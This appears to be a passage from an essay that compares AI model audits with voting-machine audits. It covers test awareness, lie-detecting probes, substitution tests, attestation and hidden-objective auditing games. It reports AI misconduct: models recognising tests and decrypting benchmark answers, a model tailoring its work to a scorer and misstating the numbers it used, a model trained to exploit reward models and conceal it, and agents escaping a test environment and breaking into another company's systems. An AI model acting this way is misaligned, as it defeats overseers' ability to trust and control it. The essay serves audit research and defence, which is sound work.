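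The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The sentence that peralice added announced a test and also said that it measured behaviour, which was close to the true purpose. Together, the findings suggest that a black-box auditor should worry about what a model thinks a test is for. They also suggest that the resulting error can go either way, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are.

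Developers know more than outsiders do about models' awareness of being tested, but they don't always publish what an auditor would need. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) discusses the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing in the report about whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

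Tests of ability have a related weakness. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A tester who saw only the correct answers would have thought the model had found them through research.

### Testing AI models under realistic conditions

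OpenAI has developed something close to parallel testing. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how the company's researchers take recent conversations with real users, remove identifying details and replay them with a new model. Because these conversations are real, they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. They also cover what people really ask, which the author of an artificial test has to guess.

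Outside auditors don't normally have access to a company's production conversations. The best they can do is use a public collection, such as WildChat. To test how well this works, researchers at OpenAI had five of the company's models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and used another model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with their best estimates for production, which only OpenAI had the data to do. They warn that people's use of AI has changed considerably in a few years, so older conversations may not reveal newer problems.

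The Alignment Forum essay *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this difficulty is hard to avoid. To learn whether tests predict how a model behaves in use, someone has to observe it in use. Indirect measures, such as whether the model mentions a test, also have to be checked against those observations. A black-box auditor can therefore make tests more realistic, but cannot measure how much realism is still missing without access to records of at least a sample of real conversations.

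### Flaws that outsiders found from outputs

Outputs can still prove that a flaw exists. In *DVSorder*, Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) explain how they used public data to find the vote-order flaw in Dominion's polling-place scanners. The flaw was in at least 11 versions of the software, which federal and state authorities had repeatedly certified. Parts of 21 states used the scanners.

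Each scanner labels every ballot record with a number, usually six digits long. Many counties publish the records with these labels, so the numbers must not reveal the order of voting. Crimmins and colleagues found that every scanner of a given model took its numbers from the same fixed cycle of one million, starting at an unpredictable point and following the cycle from there. Anyone who knew the cycle could sort the published records back into the order in which people had voted.

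Crimmins and colleagues began with about 500 numbers in voting order, from memory-card data that a third party had put online. One digit followed a pattern that repeated every ten ballots, and another followed one that repeated every hundred. This suggested that the software calculated each number by adding a fixed amount to the previous one and keeping the last six digits. If the amount ends in 3, for example, the last digit runs 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7 and then repeats. Dominion had disguised the results by substituting digits and changing their positions, but they could reverse this with pen and paper.

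For two other scanner models, the researchers had no numbers in voting order, so they compared the numbers from different scanners. If San Francisco's 571 scanners had chosen numbers at random, about 3.3 percent of scanner pairs would have shared at least one. Only 0.036 percent actually did, but those pairs often shared many numbers, as one would expect if each scanner had taken a stretch of the same cycle. No single record looked wrong, and the researchers could see the pattern only because they had outputs from many machines.

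The order matters because most scanners display a running count of ballots. A man who votes straight after his wife can note the number on the screen and later find her ballot in the published data. As David Jefferson pointed out in a comment on Springer (2026), in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, a weak random number generator does not make the software fail, so neither routine testing nor a pre-election test would catch it.

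Outputs were less useful for confirming the repair. Dominion released new software, and its certification documents described the generator as improved. Crimmins and colleagues had found no published data from it when they wrote, and they said outsiders could not fully validate a correction without the source code. New data could show that the old cycle was gone, but not whether a less obvious one had replaced it.

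Springer, a Princeton researcher who does not specialise in security, showed in 2026 how easy the flaw had become to exploit. Springer paid $20 for access to AI coding agents and gave one the DVSorder paper and two kinds of public file. Within a few hours, the agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's primary that May, or 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in the 114 counties where the method worked. The files alone were enough to match about 1 percent of early in-person voters to a ballot with certainty.

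Springer also claimed to match most of the 650 early in-person voters in Heard County to specific ballots, using check-in records and scanner logs. One reader objected that people take different amounts of time to vote, and that some check in but leave without scanning a ballot, which would shift every later match by one. Nobody could verify the matches without exposing how real people had voted. The objection is a good reason to doubt some of the matches, but it doesn't affect the recovered order, which comes from the ballot numbers, not the check-in times.

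Springer's project was also an informal black-box test of the AI model. The agent never refused or raised concerns about a task that could reveal people's votes. This one case shows that the safeguards can allow such a task, but not how often they would.

Outsiders can also catch a model giving a false account of its own work. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat on almost none of the tasks. When the automatic grader did report cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. Comparing the explanations with the model's code showed that the model had used slightly different numbers from the ones it claimed, and that the difference mattered. This required no special access, because the explanations and the code were both outputs of the model.

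An auditor can answer some questions using only a model's ordinary outputs. For example, to estimate whether a model treats two groups unfairly, an auditor can send it many pairs of requests that differ only in a name and compare the answers.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Computer scientists who studied elections eventually concluded that neither tests nor code reviews could make voting software trustworthy enough. Wallach asked one group of students to hide flaws in a voting program and another to find them by reading the code. The second group found some but missed many subtle ones. Wallach recommended a paper record that each voter could check. If voters do check it, the correctness of the software "no longer matters", because they will reject a wrong ballot and officials can count the correct ones by hand.

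In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack turned this idea into a general requirement called software independence, which says that a software error must not be able to change the result without leaving a trace. The requirement is now part of the federal standard. A paperless touchscreen machine fails it because the software that might be wrong also produces the only record. Paper ballots and an optical scanner can meet it, since anyone allowed to count the ballots can discover a scanner error. Rivest and Wack also described a stronger form, in which officials can correct the result without holding a new election.

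People still have to check the paper ballots. According to Halderman, at least 29 states required some kind of post-election audit in 2017, but many of these audits checked too few ballots or places to detect an attack reliably. Some states even allowed officials to do the audit by running the ballots through the same scanners again.

A risk-limiting audit sets the amount of checking by the risk that officials are willing to accept. In the most efficient kind, the scanner first produces a record of every ballot. Officials then draw ballots at random, find each sheet of paper and compare it with its record. If the two agree often enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and if necessary they count everything by hand. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). If no discrepancy appears, the number of ballots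 needed is approximately

*n* ≈ 2γ ln(1/α) / μ

Here α is the risk limit, the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The margin μ is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots. The constant γ is slightly greater than 1 and determines how heavily a discrepancy counts. With a risk limit of 5 percent, a γ of 1.039 and a margin of 10 percent, the formula gives 2 × 1.039 × 3.00 / 0.10, or about 63 ballots.

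The reasoning behind this small sample is much the same as for clean tests. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the lead by two votes, so software that turned a tie or a loss into a 10 percent lead must have misrecorded at least 5 percent of ballots. The chance that 59 randomly chosen ballots would include none of these is below 5 percent. The formula gives a slightly larger number so that the audit can continue after an error. A ballot on which the scanner overstated the lead by one vote adds about 14 ballots to the sample, and an overstatement of two votes adds about 68.

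An audit of a city election needs about as many ballots as an audit of a large state election with the same percentage margin. Closer elections require more ballots, and a margin of 1 percent raises the number to 623. Halderman estimated that such audits would cost less than $20 million a year for all federal elections, compared with a one-time cost of $130 million to $400 million to replace the country's paperless machines.

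A risk-limiting audit also avoids the problem of software that detects tests. Officials choose the ballots only after the scanner has recorded every vote, so the software cannot behave correctly on just the ballots that will be checked. Because the audit checks real votes, it does not depend on a test resembling an election.

But the audit works only if officials keep the paper ballots secure and the ballots show what voters wanted. Halderman cites research showing that people often fail to notice when a printed record differs from their choices. The audit also checks only the result, so the scanners in the DVSorder case could have counted every vote correctly and passed while revealing how people had voted.

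The two aims can conflict, because officials need a label on each record to find the matching sheet of paper. Crimmins and colleagues advised counties to replace the scanners' numbers with new random ones before publishing anything. They wrote a free program that does this consistently, so the public can still compare a ballot's image with its record.

### Which AI outputs have an independent record

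For some AI outputs, a user can likewise check the result without considering how the model produced it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. If a model writes a proof in the formal language Lean, a separate and much simpler program checks every step. A sound checker will reject an invalid proof even if the model is unreliable or dishonest. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, just as a voter has to read the printed ballot.

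Most outputs have a weaker record or none:

| Output | Independent record | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Quotation or reference | The original document | Whether the model left out something important |
| Computer program | Tests that the model can't see or change | Anything the tests don't cover |
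| Forecast | What later happens | Everything, until then |
| An agent's report of its work | Files and logs that the agent can't change | Why it acted as it did |
| Advice to one person | Usually none | Whether other advice would have been better |
| Refusal of a dangerous request | None | Whether different wording would have worked |

A record is useful only if the model cannot influence it, so a program's tests don't qualify if the model can adapt its work to them. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with known weaknesses in its scoring, the model did extra work outside the part that the scorer measured and tailored its solution to the test data. Like a vote count from a scanner under investigation, the resulting score was not independent evidence.

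A company could also borrow the idea of sampling after the fact. It could keep logs that its models cannot alter, let an auditor choose sessions at random after they have ended, and have people check what the models did. The 3/*n* rule would then apply to real use instead of tests. Reviewers would still miss failures they cannot recognise, and the auditor would need access to the logs, with protection for users' privacy.

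An election has one result, and officials can wait for the audit before declaring it final. They can also ignore a few misread ballots if the winner's margin is clear. An AI model, by contrast, produces a vast number of separate results, which people use immediately, and a single one may do serious harm. An auditor who finds such a failure in a sample can help prevent the next one, but has no equivalent of a recount for the person already affected.

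## API audits: what extra signals add, and whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer can show an auditor much more than a customer sees and still keep the weights on its own computers. Charnock and colleagues sort the options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each adding to the one before. They proposed the levels because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice.

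| What the developer opens | Level | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | Whether a poor result comes from inability or from holding back |
| A version without safety training | AL1 | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| A switch for the safety classifiers | AL1 | How much protection the classifiers add |
| Word probabilities | AL2 | How likely a rare answer is |
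| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | AL2 | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability |
| The classifiers' verdicts on each message | AL2 | Where the safeguards are weak |
| All activations | AL3 | Signs of lying or hidden ability that never reach the text |

Several of these options work best together. Suppose a model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure. If the version without safety training explains it, the model has the knowledge and only the safeguards stop it from answering. If that version also fails, the auditor can read its chain of thought to see whether it was trying, and then fine-tune it on similar material. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability, although a more skilled auditor might get it to succeed.

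Word probabilities let an auditor measure rare answers with far fewer requests. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who only reads answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An auditor with word probabilities can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead. If the answer has four tokens at 10 percent each, a handful of requests is enough to calculate its probability as 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This figure covers only one exact wording of the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that interfaces offering probabilities tend to include only those of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so an auditor may need access to more probabilities to measure rare answers.

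More access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out the size of a model's internal layers, and if an auditor's fine-tuning data leaked, it could help someone else bring out harmful abilities. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 clearly achievable, because companies can rely on controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements. Auditors may find it harder to get enough time. All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

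### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

The value of each signal depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating three kinds of audit. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, here a small neural network that takes whatever the interface exposes as input and outputs an answer to the audit question.

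They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how many adjustable values it contained, as a stand-in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layer nearest the output, and then layers closer to the input. The researchers ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices each time.

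In the fairness test, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, some with a large gap and some with almost none. The gap can range from 0 to 1, and extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, an auditor who wants to know how a bank's model treats two groups of applicants needs many queries and has little use for activations.

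**Substituted answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose the other input so that the answer flipped but the model seemed about equally confident. The probe had to detect these substitutions in another 1,500 small classifiers.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.50.

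With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare yes or no contains nothing that ties it to a particular input. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that the other layers have lost. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though it includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

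The last task, on lies, used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model had judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under a system prompt that told it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that prompt and gave the wrong answer on a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

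Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by about 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could make up for some of the missing access. With no hidden layers and 3,000 example conversations, the probe reached 0.90, close to the 0.92 it reached with one layer and 100 conversations. With one layer and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

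Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. A rule that sets the level of access by testing one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. It might catch 90 percent of lies and flag 5 percent of honest replies. If 1 reply in 100 is a lie, then in 10,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

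### Lies that the probe had not seen before

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probe ranked an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about a third of the time. In one set, the models lied by changing the answer they gave in neutral conditions when they were put under pressure. On that set, the probes scored 0.49 for Meta's model and 0.47 for Mistral's, no better than chance.

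More access sometimes made the probes worse. On that same set, they scored highest with word probabilities and slightly lower when they were also given hidden layers. Training on more conversations also tended to lower scores slightly on new kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. The results for Meta's model support this, since the smallest drop was for a kind of lie where the system prompt could also include an instruction to lie.

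Auditors mostly worry about models that deceive without being told to, so 0.67 is a better guide for them than 0.99. Even the 0.67 figure comes from a benchmark rather than real use.

### What one open layer would give an auditor

If a developer agreed to expose the activations of only one layer, Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor looking for a familiar kind of lie would get most of the available benefit from the layer nearest the output. For Mistral's model, earlier layers also helped. An auditor checking whether answers belong to the right inputs would want the layer nearest the input as well. Letting the auditor choose the layer for each question would therefore be better than fixing one for every audit.

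Such an interface falls between the levels in the table. Charnock and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box, but their AL2 includes no activations and their AL3 includes all of them. A separate level for one or two chosen layers would let companies agree to a smaller increase in access.

There are good reasons not to write these numbers into a standard yet. The classifiers in the fairness and substitution tasks had only five inputs and 865 adjustable values each, so their first hidden layer may reveal far more about the input than a language model's first layer does. The lie detectors were also small, with at most about 30,000 adjustable values for each level of access. They received each hidden layer only as an average over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers. If deeper layers added little, that may be because the detectors could not use the information in them.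 As Goyal and colleagues say, another method might do better with the same access.

An interface also returns whatever the developer's computers send. A company that wanted to mislead an auditor could run a different model and return that model's activations, which would be consistent with one another. The auditor therefore needs some way to check which model is running.

### How voting machines identified their own software

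Certification applies to one version of a voting system, but a county may be running another. In 2003, officials found that California counties were using Diebold software that the state had not certified. The laboratory had tested the approved version but not the one the counties used to count votes.

The usual way to compare versions is by hash, a number calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. Officials can publish the hash of the approved software and compare it with the hash of what is on a machine. But this works only if whatever calculates the second hash can be trusted, because software on the machine can be written to display the approved hash regardless of what is installed.

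Counties had no reliable way to confirm which firmware was running on the ES&S touchscreen machines that Aviv and colleagues examined, because altered firmware could skip the machine's check of itself and counties could not reliably read it from outside. The same was true of the polling-place scanner. The scanner's memory cards carried a check number, but calculating it required no secret key, so anyone who altered the data could compute a matching number. Federal investigators did manage to compare firmware in Florida, but a county could not do so routinely.

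Asking an AI model to identify itself is much like asking a voting machine to report its own software fingerprint. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models about themselves. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers to fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. Models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba mostly claimed to be Meta's LLaMA when the system prompt told them they were.

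### How an AI model can change behind the same name

Unlike a voting machine in a warehouse, which stays the same unless someone touches it, an AI model runs on the company's computers, where staff can replace it between requests without the customer noticing.

A model's system prompt can change without any change to its weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. Two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A check of the weights would have missed all three, and it would also miss changes to the safety classifiers.

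Technical faults can have a similar effect. In 2025, undetected faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for outsiders to monitor models continuously.

A seller can also substitute a cheaper model. The best evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these services and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They also tested 24 models from three of the services. Eleven failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official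 version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's interface and about 37 percent through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues say that such a test supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. Their results also don't show whether developers substitute models on their own interfaces. But an auditor who tests a model through a reseller may publish findings about a different model.

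Finally, the model can change during the audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that in the 20 business days before release, a developer may alter the model so much that the version the evaluators examined no longer resembles the one customers get. A longer audit is more thorough but leaves more time for such changes.

### Fixed snapshots and monitoring

The simplest remedy is a fixed snapshot, a version of the model that the developer offers under a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and promises not to change. An auditor can then report exactly which version the findings apply to, and other researchers can repeat the tests. But customers have to trust the developer to keep the promise, and it may not cover the system prompt and safeguards in the company's own chat app.

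Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a way to check whether a model has changed. They sent it the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers compared averages from successive 24-hour periods and flagged only very large shifts. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year.

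Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which several companies may offer under the same name. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58 percent chance of at least one within a year, though some providers made far more changes than others.

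No one could confirm most of these changes. Two providers said they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of graphics chip. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned word probabilities.

The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids that last problem by using only the text of the reply. It relies on prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are tied. Software normally divides each token's score by a setting called the temperature before calculating the probabilities. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 2.00, and a tiny change to the model raises one of them to 2.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which is too small a change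 to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50 to more than 99.9 percent, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now produces only one.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights, and had announced the change in its public change log. This confirms that the method can detect a real substitution and that a company may disclose one where few customers look.

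### Tests against a known model

Monitoring shows that something changed, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. To check that, an auditor needs a trusted copy for comparison. Cai and colleagues tested several methods of comparison and found them easy to defeat. Text classifiers could not distinguish models from their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. A statistical comparison of outputs did no better than chance when only 20 percent of replies came from the compressed version. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

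*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic to keep providers from recognizing an audit and responding to it differently. But honest providers differ in temperature, system prompts and other settings, and a test has to allow for these differences while still detecting real substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed around this problem. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. For the token at position *t*, the surprise *s*ₜ is −ln *q*ₜ, where *q*ₜ is the probability the copy gives that token. A token with a probability of 50 percent has a surprise of 0.69, and one with 1 percent has 4.6. The score for a whole reply is

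*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where *H*ₜ is the average surprise the copy would expect at that position and σₜ² is its variance. Different settings at an honest provider shift the scores of all replies together, while an occasional substitute produces a few replies that stand out. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would explain, the provider fails.

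The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of the 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Two older methods, including the rank-based test, never detected it in the main comparison. But the new test completely missed one substitute, an older release of Qwen served on Alibaba's own platform. It did not detect this model writing 10 percent of the longer replies, even with 400 requests.

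All of these comparisons require the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Claude or GPT. An auditor with early access could instead record a reference before release, such as a set of word probabilities or tied prompts from the version the company intends to sell, and compare it with the public version later. The reference would have to come from the version with its safeguards on, because a version without them is meant to behave differently. A mismatch might only mean new hardware, but the auditor could ask the company to explain it.

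It would also help if auditors stated when their reports stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds, and that auditors combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring. A test that costs cents a year is well suited to automated monitoring.

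### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep out even the person who operates the computer. When a model starts there, the hardware can calculate a hash of the program and the weights and sign it with a key built into the chip. An auditor could record this hash during the audit, and a customer's software could later request a new hash and compare the two. Nobody outside the company has to see the weights. The hardware calculates the hash, whereas the ES&S machines relied on their own software to check itself.

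Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest defence against substitution. They measured how much it slowed a model with 8 billion weights running on one chip. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced about 3 percent fewer tokens per second and took 16 percent longer to begin its reply. That slowdown seems acceptable, but frontier models are much larger and run on many chips, so the figures may not apply to them.

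A zero-knowledge proof, a kind of cryptographic proof, would let a company show that certain weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or needing special hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that producing one takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

Attestation also has limits that faster chips won't remove. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to install the system and publish enough of its software for others to interpret the hash. The hash covers only what the provider includes in it. If the system prompt and safety classifiers run elsewhere, the company can change them without affecting the hash, and the Grok incidents show how much an altered prompt can change a model's behavior.

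Attestation also would not give an auditor any information about a stronger model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover such models because they can cause harm without reaching a customer. This problem has already affected an investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside researchers who investigated could not query the main model involved. A customer's interface would not have helped them, so they depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them.

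## Weight-level audits: how inspecting a model differs from reading source code

An auditor who can run a model from its weights does not have to rely on what the developer's interface returns. This access only partly resembles source code review, the method that revealed the most far-reaching flaws in voting systems, because weights are produced by training rather than written by programmers.

### What a reader finds in code and in weights

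When the Ohio reviewers found the ES&S cartridge that bypassed every password, they could point to the place in the code, explain what it did and tell the vendor what to remove. Suppose instead that a developer had trained a language model to drop its safeguards whenever a certain phrase appeared. No line of code would contain the phrase, because training would have produced the behaviour by slightly changing a huge number of weights. The model uses those same weights for everything else it does, so the developer could not simply delete the behaviour and would have to train the model further, then test whether the behaviour was gone.

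Weights are more like the compiled program that runs on a voting machine than like its source code. Training data is closer to source code, because people can read it and the developer chose it, but its effects are harder to predict. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer can usually predict what changing a line of source code will do. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn from a document, and the model may combine many documents to learn something that none of them mentions.

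An investigation that starts with a model can lead to its training data, as one did for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers studied the problem with a tool that turns activations into text. The tool's output suggested that the model had taken one user for a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed the word to "champagne", but the model still answered in Russian. They eventually found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

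Tracing the fault to specific examples in the training data is about as close as anyone gets to tracing a model's fault to a line of code. An outside auditor with only the weights could have suspected the same thing but could not have found the faulty examples.

Some methods of source code review still work on a model, and others don't:

| Method | Voting system | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an input through the system | Read how each program handles it | Change the input, or estimate how much each part of it affects the answer |
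| Start where an attacker would | Read the cryptography and the code that handles outside data first | Start with the most dangerous behaviours, since no part of the model has a label |
| Have a colleague confirm each finding | Repeat the attack from a written description | Works just as well if the colleague gets the same access |
| Give the exact location of a flaw | File name and line number | Rarely possible |
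| Correct the flaw | Change the code and review the change | Train the model again and repeat the tests |

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The closest AI counterpart to Ohio's comparison of testers with and without source code is an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then tried to discover the objective.

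Developers often train a chatbot using a second model, the reward model, which scores its answers. The chatbot learns to write answers that score well, so if the reward model gives high scores for odd reasons, the chatbot can learn to exploit that. The model's planted objective was to do this deliberately, by giving whatever answer it predicted a reward model would score highly.

To plant it, the researchers invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 such preferences. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the list included a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes and a harmful one against advising people to see a doctor. The model learned about the paper from a large set of made-up documents. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

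Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*), and the API team failed (Goyal and colleagues). The successful teams tried several approaches, including unusual prompts and tools for interpreting activations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". A team that noticed odd behaviour could search the data for an explanation and find the documents about the Oxford paper.

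The result supports giving auditors more than an API, but it's weak evidence for giving them the weights. Each winning team had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment could not show which mattered. There was also only one API team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. Ohio's comparison had similar problems.

### Weights without the training data

Unlike people, AI agents can play this game repeatedly without remembering the answer, so researchers can change one kind of access and compare the results. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose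 to 42 percent. They had developed the agent using the same model, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Both the search tool and the interpretability tools were important to these results. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a small number of "features". A feature might stand for chocolate or government regulation, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that trigger it. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that the first autoencoder was partly a complicated way of searching the training data.

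Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, was meant to avoid this problem. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

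FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained this tool on general text that did not include the made-up documents, then had new agents play the game. Without access to any training data, agents with the tool found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other tools. This is the best evidence so far that weights alone can reveal a hidden objective. At 12 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 72 percent chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of at least one success, but an auditor would not know which reports were right.

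Training data still made the task much easier. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there. Giving auditors more records can therefore make an audit less effective if they start by searching the wrong ones.

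An auditor can't always find the cause in the data, though. Anthropic points out that the harmful examples may be extremely rare, or that no particular examples may be responsible. Access to the weights would then be more useful than it was in this game, where the researchers had written thousands of pages about the secret.

The choice of layer also mattered. The tool found references to reward models just before the middle of the network. Two thirds of the way through, it found only individual preferences. An auditor whose agreement covered only the later layer would have missed the most important clue.

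### When the translation is wrong

The natural language autoencoder produces text, which is much easier to read than a list of numbers but can seem more accurate than it is, because the autoencoder sometimes invents details. While the model was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch such a mistake by checking the original text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

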